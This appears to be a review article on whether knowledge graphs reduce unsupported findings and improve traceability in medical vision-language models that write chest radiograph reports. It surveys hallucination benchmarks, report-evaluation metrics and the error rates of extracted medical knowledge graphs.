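# Knowledge graphs in medical vision-language models: do they reduce unsupported clinical claims and make claims traceable?

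## The two kinds of support a clinical claim needs

A medical vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a chest radiograph, it can draft the report that a radiologist would otherwise write, or answer a question about the image. An image encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model processes these much as it processes words, producing its text one fragment at a time. *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026), a review of the field, classes these systems as tools for drafting and decision support, not as substitutes for a radiologist's reasoning.

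A radiology report has two main parts. The findings section describes what is visible, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the left lung, or no fracture. The impression condenses those findings and draws the diagnostic conclusion. Its form depends heavily on the habits of the physician who writes it, according to *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*. So a report mixes description with inference, often within one sentence.

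Models sometimes write unsupported claims, which are statements that lack support from the patient's evidence, from medical knowledge, or from both. One proposed remedy is to tie the text to a knowledge graph, but how much that can help depends on which kind of support is missing.

### Graphs, triples and retrieval

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network, with entities as nodes and the relations between them as labelled edges. Each fact is a triple of an entity, a relation and a second entity, such as "heart failure – may cause – pleural effusion" (fluid between the lung and the chest wall). A graph is curated when its facts come from vetted sources and people have checked at least some of them. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Graph Applications in Medical Imaging Analysis*, trace the idea to a "semantic net" that Richens proposed in 1956, though the name only became popular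 after Google built a graph for web search in 2012. They found 21 studies from 2006 to 2021 that applied knowledge graphs to medical images. More than half concerned disease classification, and only 17.4% of the applications involved writing reports.

Retrieval-augmented generation means fetching outside material and giving it to the model before or while it writes. A typical system turns the question or the image into a search query, picks the closest matches from a store, and adds them to the model's input alongside the image. The store may hold textbook passages, other patients' reports or triples. Retrieval is one of several ways to get a graph's contents into a model, and most retrieval systems don't use a graph. To fetch the right triples, a system must first do linking, which means matching a finding in the image or text to the node that represents it in the graph.

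In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a review of 44 studies, Basu and Huynh (2026) report that retrieval reduced hallucinations by 30–50% and knowledge graphs reduced them by 25–45%. They define hallucinations as plausible output that is factually wrong or made up. Only 11 of the studies concern radiology or medical imaging, and the studies define their outcomes differently, so neither range reliably predicts the reduction for a model that reads images.

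### One statement, two patients

A diagnostic claim usually needs both patient evidence and medical knowledge. Patient evidence is what is known about the particular patient from the image, the radiologist's report, laboratory values and history. Medical knowledge is what is true of patients in general, such as which diseases cause which findings. Suppose a model writes that a patient's pleural effusion suggests heart failure. The image has to show an effusion, and effusions have to be linked to heart failure in a way that makes the suggestion reasonable. If there is no effusion, the claim is unsupported even though the link is real.

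*Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues, 2026), which is about programs that check finished statements, gives a clearer example. The statement "cardiomegaly is absent" (cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart) cites a sentence from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, stating that there is no associated cardiomegaly. If a patient's report describes a normal heart size, the statement is right and the citation supports it, but if the report describes an enlarged heart, the same statement with the same citation is wrong.

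The reference sentence is the same for both patients, so any check that reads only the statement and that sentence must give both the same score. If the check accepts the statement, it is wrong about the second patient, and if it rejects the statement, it is wrong about the first. Replacing the sentence with a triple, or adding more triples, does not change this, because a graph of general facts is also the same for every patient. Such a graph can supply medical knowledge but cannot by itself supply patient evidence.

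A graph can make a finding more or less likely. For example, an effusion is more likely if the patient has known heart failure. But the heart failure is itself patient evidence, and a higher likelihood of effusion is not an observation of one. Some graphs also describe individual patients. Wang and colleagues list Chest ImaGenome, a collection of 242,072 chest images with a graph of the contents of each. Such a graph contains patient evidence, but it is only as accurate as the image reading that produced it.

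The support a general graph does provide is also weaker than it may look. The triple about heart failure runs from the disease to the finding, but writing a report requires inferring the disease from the finding. Infection and cancer also cause effusions, so a system that retrieves one true triple and treats it as proof of a diagnosis is making an unsound inference.

Other authors make a similar distinction when they classify errors. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) separates text that is inconsistent with the image from text that is inconsistent with world knowledge. Basu and Huynh adopt a classification with the same two categories and a third for text that contradicts itself. These schemes sort errors by what they contradict, but a claim can lack support without contradicting anything, as when a model mentions an earlier scan that nobody supplied.

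An experiment similar to the cardiomegaly example gives a sense of how far current models rely on general knowledge when they should rely on the patient. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) kept a yes-or-no question about a finding fixed and swapped in another patient's radiograph for which the correct answer was the opposite. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes whatever the image. The three vision-language models that did respond to the image changed only 48.4–53.6% of their originally correct answers, so about half of those answers stayed the same even though they were wrong for the new patient. None of these models had a knowledge graph.

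In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images that they had never attached. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing medical images, its answers leaned towards disease, with melanoma and heart attack among the common ones. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions of a chest radiograph benchmark, and it beat radiologists on the held-out questions by more than 10% on average without seeing any images. These models had plenty of medical knowledge, or at least statistical traces of it, but no evidence about the patient, and more medical facts would not have supplied that evidence.

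### How often models write findings that are not there

*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) provides the most detailed count for chest radiographs. It uses 856 frontal radiographs of 220 patients from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a single hospital, grouped by number of abnormal findings: 153 normal, 212 with one finding, 241 with two or three, and 250 with four or more. Six models received each image three times, once to describe all findings, once to answer a yes-or-no question about a particular finding, and once to give a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that might explain the image), producing 15,408 outputs.

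The models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, InternVL2, LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL and BiomedCLIP. BiomedCLIP compares the image with a fixed list of findings and reports those that match closely enough. It writes no free text, so it serves mainly as a contrast to the other five.

Wang and Li use "hallucination" broadly, for eight types of error: fabricating a finding, omitting one, misplacing it, misjudging its severity, reasoning wrongly from it, giving generic template text, contradicting oneself, and inventing specific details. Omissions, which are not unsupported claims, made up 30.2% of the 44,888 errors counted, and fabrications made up 50.3%. A keyword program that allows for negation compared every output with 12 labels drawn from the radiologist's report, and a language model then classified the errors by type and severity for five of the six models. The keyword program had an F1 score of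 0.959 (1 is perfect) on 250 outputs that two of the researchers labelled by hand.

| Model | Outputs with a hallucination | The same, normal radiographs only | Outputs with a severe hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 61.9% | 7.6% | 36.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 67.1% | 69.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.1% | 54.0% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.2% | 89.1% | 43.0% |
| InternVL2 | 76.6% | 70.8% | 71.4% |
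| Qwen2-VL | 82.3% | 43.4% | 80.2% |

The first two columns of figures come from the keyword program, and the last comes from the language model judge. The judge catches errors that keywords miss, so LLaVA-NeXT's severe rate can exceed its overall rate. Because GPT-5.1 helped judge the other models, its own severe rate comes from the keyword program alone and may be too low.

The column on normal radiographs is the most informative about unsupported claims. A normal film has no finding to omit, so every error the keyword program records there is a fabrication. All five text-writing models fabricated findings on normal films, in 43.4% to 89.1% of outputs. Wang and Li add that errors are most severe on normal films. The judge did rate a larger share of errors severe there (51.9%, against 27.4–43.8% in the other groups), but only Gemini 3 Flash had its highest rate of severe errors per output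 on normal films.

These rates are probably higher than a radiologist would see in drafted reports. Wang and Li acknowledge that asking for a differential diagnosis invites speculation, and this request produced hallucinations in 96.5–98.8% of the text-writing models' outputs. But simply asking for a description of the image still produced them in 81.7–97.2%. The rates also come from a single hospital and may not hold elsewhere. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) found that one model, CheXagent, had a false-positive rate for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) that was 56 percentage points higher on MIMIC-CXR than on a second public collection.

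How a study defines hallucination affects the reported rate even more. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three thoracic radiologists rate reports from five medical models on 478 emergency patients, and found hallucinations in 0.3% to 17.4% of them. They counted only information that nobody could derive from a single frontal radiograph, such as a comparison with an earlier film. They classed a falsely reported pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) as a diagnostic error. Using a similar definition, the Stanford radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong estimated in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* that 15–20% of generated reports contain hallucinations, and she saw rates from 5% to 55% across four models.

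Wang and Li tested three ways of reducing the errors without a knowledge graph. Asking yes-or-no questions instead of requesting a description lowered the hallucination rate by 55 percentage points on average, but much of that gain may be an artefact. The right answer was yes in 79% of the questions, so a model that always says yes would be wrong 21% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT, which both tended to answer yes, had hallucination rates of 20.8% and 20.9%. Flagging long outputs for review works better. A cut-off at 745 characters caught 68.7% of the outputs with hallucinations and correctly left 89.3% of the others unflagged. Within the yes-or-no questions, however, length did not predict hallucinations.

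The third method, a vote, kept a finding only if at least three of the six models mentioned it. This cut the fabrication rate from 0.329 to 0.054 but raised the omission rate from 0.124 to 0.530, so the vote missed more than half of the findings that were present. Any claim that a graph reduces fabrication also needs to be checked for a rise in omissions, since a model can always avoid unsupported claims by making fewer claims.

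None of the six models is current, and newer ones have since been through related tests but not this one. RadLE 2.0, described in The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, tested 16 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, on 200 radiology cases. On a scale that penalises confident mistakes, the best model scored 758 of 2,000 points and the radiologists scored 988.7, but the test covers diagnoses, not findings invented on normal films. *RadMatch* (2026) compared chest radiograph reports from ten specialised and general models with radiologists' own reports. On MIMIC-CXR, the best models still made 2.08 clinically significant errors per report, while the radiologists' reports contain an average of 2.9 significant findings.

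*Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of the newest models. It paired 40 real chest radiographs with synthetic photographs of the outside of the body. In one version, the photograph shows a sign of the disease that the radiograph suggests, such as the crusted blisters of chickenpox with a radiograph that fits chickenpox pneumonia. In the other, the same person has ordinary acne. Given only the acne-type photographs, GPT-6 Astra described a nonexistent but clinically significant abnormality in 37.5% of cases, Gemini 4 Argon in 35% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 25%. Adding the radiograph raised the rates to 57.5%, 45% and 45%, although Gemini's increase could be due to chance. When the photograph and radiograph did belong together, adding the radiograph made all three models more accurate.

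The link between chickenpox pneumonia and crusted blisters is correct medical knowledge of the kind a curated graph holds, and the models had learned it in training. It helped when the patient fitted the pattern but led them to misread the skin when the patient did not. This experiment did not test whether triples supplied by a graph would have the same effect, but there is no reason to assume that true facts can only help.

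### Fewer unsupported claims, and claims a reader can trace

Every system that ties a vision-language model to a graph therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the graph reduces the number of unsupported claims. Answering it requires an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. Here, that means running the same model on the same images with and without the graph. The second question is whether a reader can trace a claim back to the evidence that produced it. This traceability requires provenance, the recorded source and date of each fact or observation.

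A system can reduce unsupported claims without making the remaining claims traceable. The three-vote rule in HalluCXR removed most fabrications, but a reader learns from it only how many models mentioned an effusion, not where it lies in the image or why it matters. A claim can also be traceable but unsupported. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026), a pilot on 100 chest radiograph studies, examines unsupported findings that also appear in the retrieved reports of other patients. A reader could trace such a finding to a real document about the wrong person. In the cardiomegaly example, the citation likewise leads to a genuine sentence in a respected reference work, but the statement is false for the patient with the enlarged heart.

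## How unsupported claims are counted

An ablation can show whether a graph reduces unsupported claims only if researchers can count them. Reading thousands of reports takes radiologists a long time, so most studies use a program that compares each generated report with the reference report a radiologist wrote for the same image. These programs count different things as claims, so they can detect different errors.

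Many of them report precision, recall and F1. If TP is the number of findings in both reports, FP the number only in the generated report, and FN the number only in the reference, then:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Findings that the model adds lower precision, and findings that it omits lower recall. F1 is high only when both are high.

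Suppose a reference report lists pulmonary edema (fluid in the lung tissue) and pleural effusion. A model's report lists edema, effusion and pneumonia, and adds that these are "consistent with heart failure". The reference contains neither the pneumonia finding nor the heart failure inference, and measures differ in how they treat these two claims.

### Matching words and labels

The oldest measures compare wording. BLEU calculates what share of the generated report's word sequences, usually up to four words long, also occur in the reference. ROUGE calculates how much of the reference's wording the generated report recovers. Neither measures meaning. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, point out that changing "a pleural effusion" to "no pleural effusion" reverses the finding but keeps most of the words. A correct paraphrase, such as "fluid surrounds the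 left lung", may share no words with the reference.

CheXbert (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) is a language model trained to reduce a report to fourteen labels. Twelve are for abnormalities, including edema, pleural effusion and pneumonia, and one is for support devices. The model marks each of these thirteen as positive, negative, uncertain or blank (not mentioned). The fourteenth, "no finding", can only be positive or blank. To score a generated report, a program labels both that report and the reference report, then compares the labels.

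In the example, two labels match, one is extra and none is missing, so precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. The heart failure claim does not affect the score because heart failure is not one of the fourteen labels. If the model had written "consistent with cystic fibrosis" instead, the score would still be 0.8.

*Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* (2026) reports that many papers use only five of the labels: atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion. Pneumonia is not one of them, so the example gets a perfect F1 of 1 on this version despite two unsupported claims. Some papers pool the counts for all conditions, while others average the F1 of each condition, so rare conditions count as much as common ones. CheXbert scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

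The labels contain errors. On 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, CheXbert's average F1 against a radiologist's labels was 0.798, almost the same as a second radiologist's 0.805. But CheXbert's F1 for individual findings ranged from 0.940 for atelectasis to 0.534 for "pleural other", a category for less common abnormalities of the lung's lining.

### Comparing graphs of the two reports

RadGraph F1 covers a wider range of claims. In *RadGraph*, Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) used 500 reports annotated by radiologists to train a program that turns a report into a small graph. Each node is a word or phrase from the report, classed as either a body part or an observation, and the program marks observations as definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. Three relations connect the nodes. "Located at" links an observation to a body part, "modify" links a word such as "small" to the thing it describes,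 and "suggestive of" links an observation to another that the radiologist infers from it. Like the graphs in Chest ImaGenome, these graphs hold patient evidence, not medical knowledge.

*Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* sets out how the score works:

1. The program builds a graph of each report.
2. It counts the nodes that match in both text and type.
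3. It counts the edges that match in both end nodes and in the relation.
4. It calculates one F1 for nodes and another for edges, and averages them.

If the program extracts all four terms in the example, two of the four nodes match the reference, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and node F1 is 0.67. If it also adds "suggestive of" edges from the findings to heart failure, none of them match the reference, so edge F1 is 0 and the final score is 0.33.

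RadGraph F1 penalises the heart failure claim only because the radiologist did not write it. It does not test whether edema and effusion make heart failure likely. The penalty would still apply if the radiologist had written "cardiac decompensation", which means much the same thing. Inferences also have little effect on the score in practice, since only 3.9% of the relations that Jain and colleagues' program extracted from 220,763 MIMIC-CXR reports were "suggestive of".

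The program also makes mistakes. Its F1 for extracting relations was 0.82 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.73 on reports from a second hospital. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* concludes that even a perfectly faithful report would score well below 1, and gives a range of 0.15 to 0.49 for typical published systems. This limit applies only to reports worded differently from the reference. An exact copy would score 1, because the program would make the same mistakes on both.

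### Language models as judges

Newer measures give both reports to a language model. For GREEN, Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, had GPT-4 annotate 100,000 pairs of chest radiograph reports and trained a smaller open model to produce the same annotations. The model counts matched findings and six types of error: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference lacks, and a missing comparison. It also separates clinically significant errors from insignificant ones. The score is

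GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

or 0 if nothing matches. In the example, GREEN is 2/3 if the judge counts only the pneumonia as a significant error and 1/2 if it also counts the heart failure claim. The instructions leave room for doubt. The version that *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) reproduces asks the judge to count false findings, then tells it to "evaluate only the findings that appear in both reports". A false finding appears in only one.

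RadFact, from *MAIRA-2* (2024), splits the generated and reference reports into phrases with one finding each. A language model then judges whether each phrase is supported by the other report. Logical precision is the share of generated phrases that the reference supports, and logical recall is the share of reference phrases that the generated report supports. Logical precision comes closest to a direct count of unsupported claims. In the example, the reference supports two of the four generated phrases, so logical precision is 1/2. It could rise to 3/4 if a lenient judge accepted heart failure as a fair conclusion from edema and effusion. The MAIRA-2 model had a logical precision of 57% on PadChest and 71% on IU-Xray, two public collections, so the references did not support 43% and 29% of its phrases.

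*RadMatch* extracts the findings from each report, matches them, and grades every difference by type and clinical significance, so a reader can trace each counted error to a pair of findings. This makes the count easier to check but not much more accurate. Asking the same language model only for the number of significant errors produced counts that agreed with radiologists' about as well on most benchmarks. Newer judge models did not help much either, and GPT-6 Astra did no better than an open model that runs on consumer hardware.

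### Entity probing, and what F1 can hide

Entity probing shows the model an image and asks about one finding at a time, such as "Does the patient have edema?", instead of checking a generated report. In *Reducing Hallucinations of Medical Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to derive the correct yes-or-no answers from the reference reports, producing 9,411 questions for MIMIC-CXR. Yes-or-no answers avoid the problem of paraphrase, but a model that correctly answers "no" to pneumonia may still mention pneumonia when it writes a report.

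Chu and colleagues tested RadFM, a medical vision-language model, with and without retrieving the five most similar images from other patients and their reports. The retrieved material included no knowledge graph. With retrieval, F1 rose from 0.381 to 0.721 even though precision fell from 0.921 to 0.770, which means the share of "yes" answers that were wrong rose from about 8% to 23%. F1 improved because recall rose from 0.206 to 0.920, as RadFM missed far fewer findings.

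If these figures pool all the questions, false "yes" answers rose from about 2 to about 27 for every 100 findings that were present. It is unclear how the figures were averaged, because the printed F1 scores differ from 0.34 and 0.84, the harmonic means of the printed precision and recall. A doctor might still prefer the second version because it finds far more disease. But the result suggests that retrieval increases unsupported claims.

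Precision alone would be no better as a target, as the three-vote rule in HalluCXR showed. RadMatch includes a baseline that gives the same normal report whatever the image shows, so it never invents an abnormality. On MIMIC-CXR, this fixed report made 2.53 significant errors per report, not far above the best model's 2.08. Across three chest radiograph collections, only 6 of 30 model runs did better than the fixed report.

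### How well the measures agree with radiologists

Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, compared the measures on false findings specifically. They first used ReXVal, a benchmark of 50 chest radiograph studies with four alternative reports each, in which six radiologists counted the errors. The benchmark's creators chose the alternatives from other patients' real reports because they scored highly on an automatic measure. Schwartz and colleagues then had two radiologists mark errors in 100 reports written by two vision-language models.

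The table gives the percentage of report pairs that each measure ranked in the same order as the radiologists, where 50% is chance. It includes *CRIMSON* (2026), a language model measure that weights errors by clinical severity.

| Measure | Retrieved reports (ReXVal) | Model-written reports, reader 1 | Model-written reports, reader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 42.2% | 47.4% | 62.7% |
| ROUGE-L | 46.1% | 44.6% | 65.7% |
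| CheXbert F1 | 56.2% | 48.5% | 60.8% |
| RadGraph F1 | 67.2% | 42.9% | 57.7% |
| GREEN | 71.4% | 51.6% | 58.7% |
| RadFact | 76.9% | 57.6% | 58.0% |
| CRIMSON | 77.7% | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| The other radiologist | – | 71.0% | 57.5% |

On the retrieved reports, RadGraph F1 and the language model judges were clearly better than chance. On model-written reports, the kind that matters for testing a graph, only CRIMSON was clearly better than chance for both readers. The columns are not strictly comparable, because the first compares reports on the same image and the others compare reports on different images. The second sample is also small, and the radiologists did not agree closely. Even so, a modest gain in GREEN or RadGraph F1 is weak evidence that a model invents fewer findings.

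Other studies use Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of report pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Huang and colleagues used it to compare metric scores with radiologists' total error counts on two sets of model-written reports, RadEvalX (100 reports) and RadEvalExpert (624). Tau on the two sets was 0.448 and 0.180 for GREEN, 0.227 and 0.014 for RadGraph F1, and 0.288 and 0.261 for a count of the findings in the two reports being compared, without checking any of them.

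Part of this is an artefact of report length. Longer reports offer more chances for error, so any measure that tracks length will also track the number of errors. GREEN and RadGraph F1 are ratios, which removes much of the effect of length. When Huang and colleagues turned their own judge's error count into an F1, its tau on 200 of the RadEvalExpert reports fell from 0.320 to 0.111. A high tau therefore does not prove that a measure finds the right errors. *ReEvalMed* (2025) likewise argues that correlation with radiologists' counts is not enough to show that a measure is clinically reliable.

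The results also vary between studies. *ReportQA* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GREEN on the same 100 RadEvalX reports and got a tau of 0.315, rather than 0.448, and 0.124 for RadGraph F1. Different software versions may explain why the studies differ. *RadEval* (2025) found GREEN the most reliable single measure of clinically significant errors, but none of the measures it tested tracked insignificant errors.

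### When the reference report leaves something out

All the measures in the table assume that the reference is complete, but radiologists don't write down everything they see. Follow-up reports often cover only what is new or has changed (Wang, Figueredo and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey of Deep Learning-Based Radiology Report Generation Using Multimodal Data*). The pneumonia in the example might be real, and the radiologist may have left it out because an earlier report had already described it.

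When the reference report does not mention an abnormality, RadMatch treats this as evidence that the abnormality is absent. It acknowledges that some of the findings it counts as unsupported may therefore be true. Comparing the two texts also cannot detect a finding that both the reference and the generated report omit.

A measure that agrees with radiologists may not be good at finding claims that the image fails to support. According to ReEvalMed, the radiologists who annotated ReXVal compared a generated report with a reference report, so agreement with them shows that a measure is good at finding differences between two texts.

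Schwartz and colleagues' own measure, RadRef, does not use a reference report. Instead, a vision-language model estimates from the radiograph how likely each of 69 findings is. One version of the score for false findings counts every finding that is reported as present but that the model estimates to be less than 25% likely. On model-written reports, this version agreed with the radiologists' average count in 61.1% of pairs. RadRef avoids the problem of gaps in the reference report, but it adds the errors of another model that reads images.

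### Measures that share the system's graph

A test of a knowledge graph can also go wrong if the measure uses the same graph as the system, because the score then shows how closely the text follows the graph rather than how often its claims are supported. Suppose the graph contains the triple "edema – suggests – heart failure", and the system adds "consistent with heart failure" whenever it detects edema. A measure that looks up each claim in that graph will count this one as supported every time, even for a patient whose edema comes from kidney failure. If a triple is wrong, the system will repeat the error and the measure will count it as supported. If a true fact is missing from the graph, a model that states it will score worse than one that never goes beyond the graph.

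In radiology, this is most likely to happen with RadGraph, because researchers use it both to build systems and to score them. Wang, Figueredo and colleagues list two report generators that use RadGraph as their knowledge base. *AR-RRG* (2026) describes another system, FactMM-RAG, which uses RadGraph to find pairs of reports that state the same facts and trains its retrieval program on those pairs. If RadGraph F1 then scores the output, some of the gain may come from retrieving text that RadGraph processes in the same way, mistakes included. The score still depends on the patient's reference report, so the result is not completely circular. A measure that doesn't use RadGraph would show how much of the gain is real.

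A milder version of the problem arises when a system and its metric share a list of findings. *CCD* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) guides a vision-language model with an image classifier that predicts the fourteen CheXpert labels, and one of its measures, CheXbert F1, uses the same labels. The system uses no graph and no retrieval. The classifier bases its predictions on the patient's image, so a higher score can reflect better image reading. But neither the guidance nor the CheXbert score covers claims outside the labels, such as heart failure. RadGraph F1, which covers more, also rose, by up to 17% on MIMIC-CXR, so the benefit is probably not confined to the labels.

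A measure's vocabulary can affect its results even when no system shares that vocabulary. RadRef's agreement with radiologists about omissions fell from 70.2% to 55.7% when Schwartz and colleagues replaced its list of findings with 62 terms from SNOMED CT, a standard clinical terminology.

### What a sound test needs

A sound ablation of a graph would report false findings and omissions separately, along with the number of claims per report. It would also include the fixed normal report as a baseline and at least one measure independent of the system's graph.

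A sound evaluation would also have radiologists read the claims. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) specifies that such a study needs anonymised reports in random order, at least two radiologists who do not know which system wrote each report, and rules fixed in advance for settling disagreements. The radiologists would rate unsupported and missed findings, among other errors. The paper's own assessment, in which two physicians reviewed 22 examinations, found fewer unsupported claims of some kinds with retrieval, but errors overall remained frequent. Blinded reading is feasible on a larger scale. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (2026), five radiologists rated reports on 300 cases without knowing which ones the model had written.

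To evaluate a knowledge graph, the readers should judge each claim separately, using the image and the patient's history as well as the reference report. They should record whether the patient evidence supports the claim and, separately, whether medical knowledge supports it. In the example, the pneumonia claim would fail the first check if the image showed no sign of pneumonia. The heart failure claim might pass both checks, even though CheXbert ignores it and RadGraph F1 counts it as an error.

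Even careful readers disagree about the same report. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists gave generated reports the same risk rating in only 55% of cases. Ostmeier and colleagues calculated that pairs of the six ReXVal radiologists differed by an average of 0.83 significant errors per report. A graph that removed half an error per report could be a real improvement, but showing it would require many reports and several readers for each.

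## Where the graph's facts come from and how often they are wrong

A triple can support a claim only if the triple is true, and how likely that is depends on how the graph was built. Some graphs are based on vocabularies that expert committees maintain, and others merge existing databases. A growing number consist of triples that a language model extracted from guidelines, papers or past radiology reports.

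### Expert vocabularies

The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) merges medical vocabularies from many organisations, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share one identifier. The US National Library of Medicine maintains it. The library counts about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 source vocabularies in the first release of 2026, up from 3.49 million concepts and 190 sources in the previous release.

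UMLS also contains relations, so it can serve as a graph. Klila, Bannour Souihi and colleagues (2026) built one from the first 2024 release in *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models*. They started with 62.9 million relations of 1,035 types and kept 34.2 million after removing non-English concepts and relations that joined a concept to itself. Where a relation had no specific label, they used a more general one. A triple that doesn't specify how two concepts are related gives a clinical claim very little support.

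A program can also misread the direction of a relation. UMLS relations run from the second concept to the first, so a program that reads a causal triple from left to right gets cause and effect backwards. For example, one of the paper's triples lists a rare neurological disorder, then "cause of", then autoimmune diseases, and the sentence generated from it correctly names autoimmune diseases as the cause.

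RadLex is a smaller vocabulary for radiology. In 2005 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) set up six committees to write it, with representatives of more than 30 organisations, and they published the first 7,500 terms a year later. According to RSNA, it now has over 75,000 terms, and its key purpose is to let different information systems exchange reports. BioPortal's *Radiology Lexicon* (2025), a catalogue entry for version 4.3, lists 46,900 classes and 52 properties. About 92% of the classes have no definition, so a program that matches a finding to RadLex often gets only a name. Updates are irregular, with uploads in November 2020, November 2024 and December 2025.

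Experts have vetted the terms in both vocabularies, but vetting a term does not verify the claims about disease that use it. For example, "pleural effusion" is a valid entry whether or not any edge connects it to heart failure.

### Merged databases

Chandak, Huang and Zitnik (2023), in *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*, created the widely used graph PrimeKG by merging 20 existing databases into 129,375 nodes and 4,050,249 relationships, covering 17,080 diseases. PrimeKG has 29 types of relationship, according to *BioMedKG*, which extends it. These include indications, contraindications and off-label uses of drugs, which other graphs usually lack, according to the Zitnik Lab's *Precision Medicine Oriented Knowledge Graph*. Much of the rest of the graph concerns genes, proteins and biological pathways, which rarely matter in a radiology report.

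*Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared PrimeKG's contraindications with the drugs patients received during 28,582 intensive care stays. In 29.9% of the stays, the patient received a drug that PrimeKG lists as contraindicated for an organ problem that showed in their laboratory values but not in their coded diagnoses. Some of these cases may be oversights, and doctors sometimes prescribe a contraindicated drug deliberately. But a rate that high may also mean that some of PrimeKG's contraindications are broader than those doctors follow in practice.

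The same laboratory has since built a larger graph, OptimusKG, with 21.8 million edges. *Unifying biomedical knowledge in a modern multimodal graph* (Vittor, Noori and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier graphs because they are often released as a single snapshot that soon goes out of date, and most do not record where their facts came from. OptimusKG allows only one edge between any two entities. When its sources disagree about the relation, a fixed priority list picks one, but the graph keeps every source's version and flags potential conflicts.

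Vittor and colleagues had an AI agent search the scientific literature for support for a sample of the edges. It found support for 70.0% of them. The other 30% may still be correct, since most came from experimental and genomic databases, whose results may not have reached the literature yet. The agent also found support for 16.6% of deliberately false edges, so finding support does not prove that an edge is correct.

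### Extraction from guidelines and papers

Language models can quickly turn a guideline into thousands of triples, but their error rates vary widely. *MEDAKA* (2025), a graph about drugs, has a relatively low error rate. People checked 3,549 of its triples and judged 96.6% correct, 2.5% partly correct and 0.9% wrong.

*GraphMERT* (Belova, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results from papers on diabetes. A graph produced by a general language model with 32 billion parameters scored 40.2% for factual accuracy. The paper's own extraction model, 400 times smaller and trained for the task, scored 69.8%. The paper advises against using graphs generated by general language models in medicine, although it is also promoting its own model as an alternative.

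Guidelines are a more authoritative source, but extraction from them can fail just as badly. In *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three language models extracted triples from the 2024 edition of a Chinese diabetes guideline. Experts labelled a sample of 1,888 triples and found 859 of them wrong, or 45.5%. Among the wrong triples:

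- 58.2% contradicted the source passage or had no support in it
- 21.1% had the wrong entity, or one that was too broad or too narrow
- 10.8% had an imprecise relation
- 6.6% turned a fact that holds only under certain conditions into a general one
- 3.3% reversed the direction of the relation

All three models extracted the same 82 wrong triples, so agreement between them did not rule out error. Triples that leave out a condition may be especially dangerous, because a treatment that suits one group of patients then appears to suit everyone.

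A reported error rate also depends on who checked the triples and against what. *ChronoMedKG* (2026) contains 460,497 triples about diseases taken from PrimeKG. Its error rate was 7.3% against Orphadata, a database of rare diseases. Three language models checked triples that go beyond existing databases and accepted 87.9% of them. In *Text-Attributed Knowledge Graph Enrichment with Large Language Models for Medical Concept Representation* (2026), two clinicians gave 50 model-inferred edges an average rating of 4.84. Even if all 50 edges were right, a sample that small could not exclude an error rate of about 6%. The sample also covered only the ten most frequent relation types, and rare relations are probably harder to get right.

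### The ophthalmic graph behind HalluciGuard-Eye

HalluciGuard-Eye is a vision-language model that reads retinal photographs and other eye scans and draws on a graph as it writes. Wu, Ai and Wu (2026), in *HalluciGuard-eye*, built the graph from guidelines by American, European and international ophthalmology bodies, the eye chapters of the ICD-11 disease classification, standard grading scales, and papers indexed in PubMed. They extracted triples from structured sources with fixed rules and from prose with a trained language model. On 500 human-annotated triples, precision was 92.4% and recall was 87.6%.

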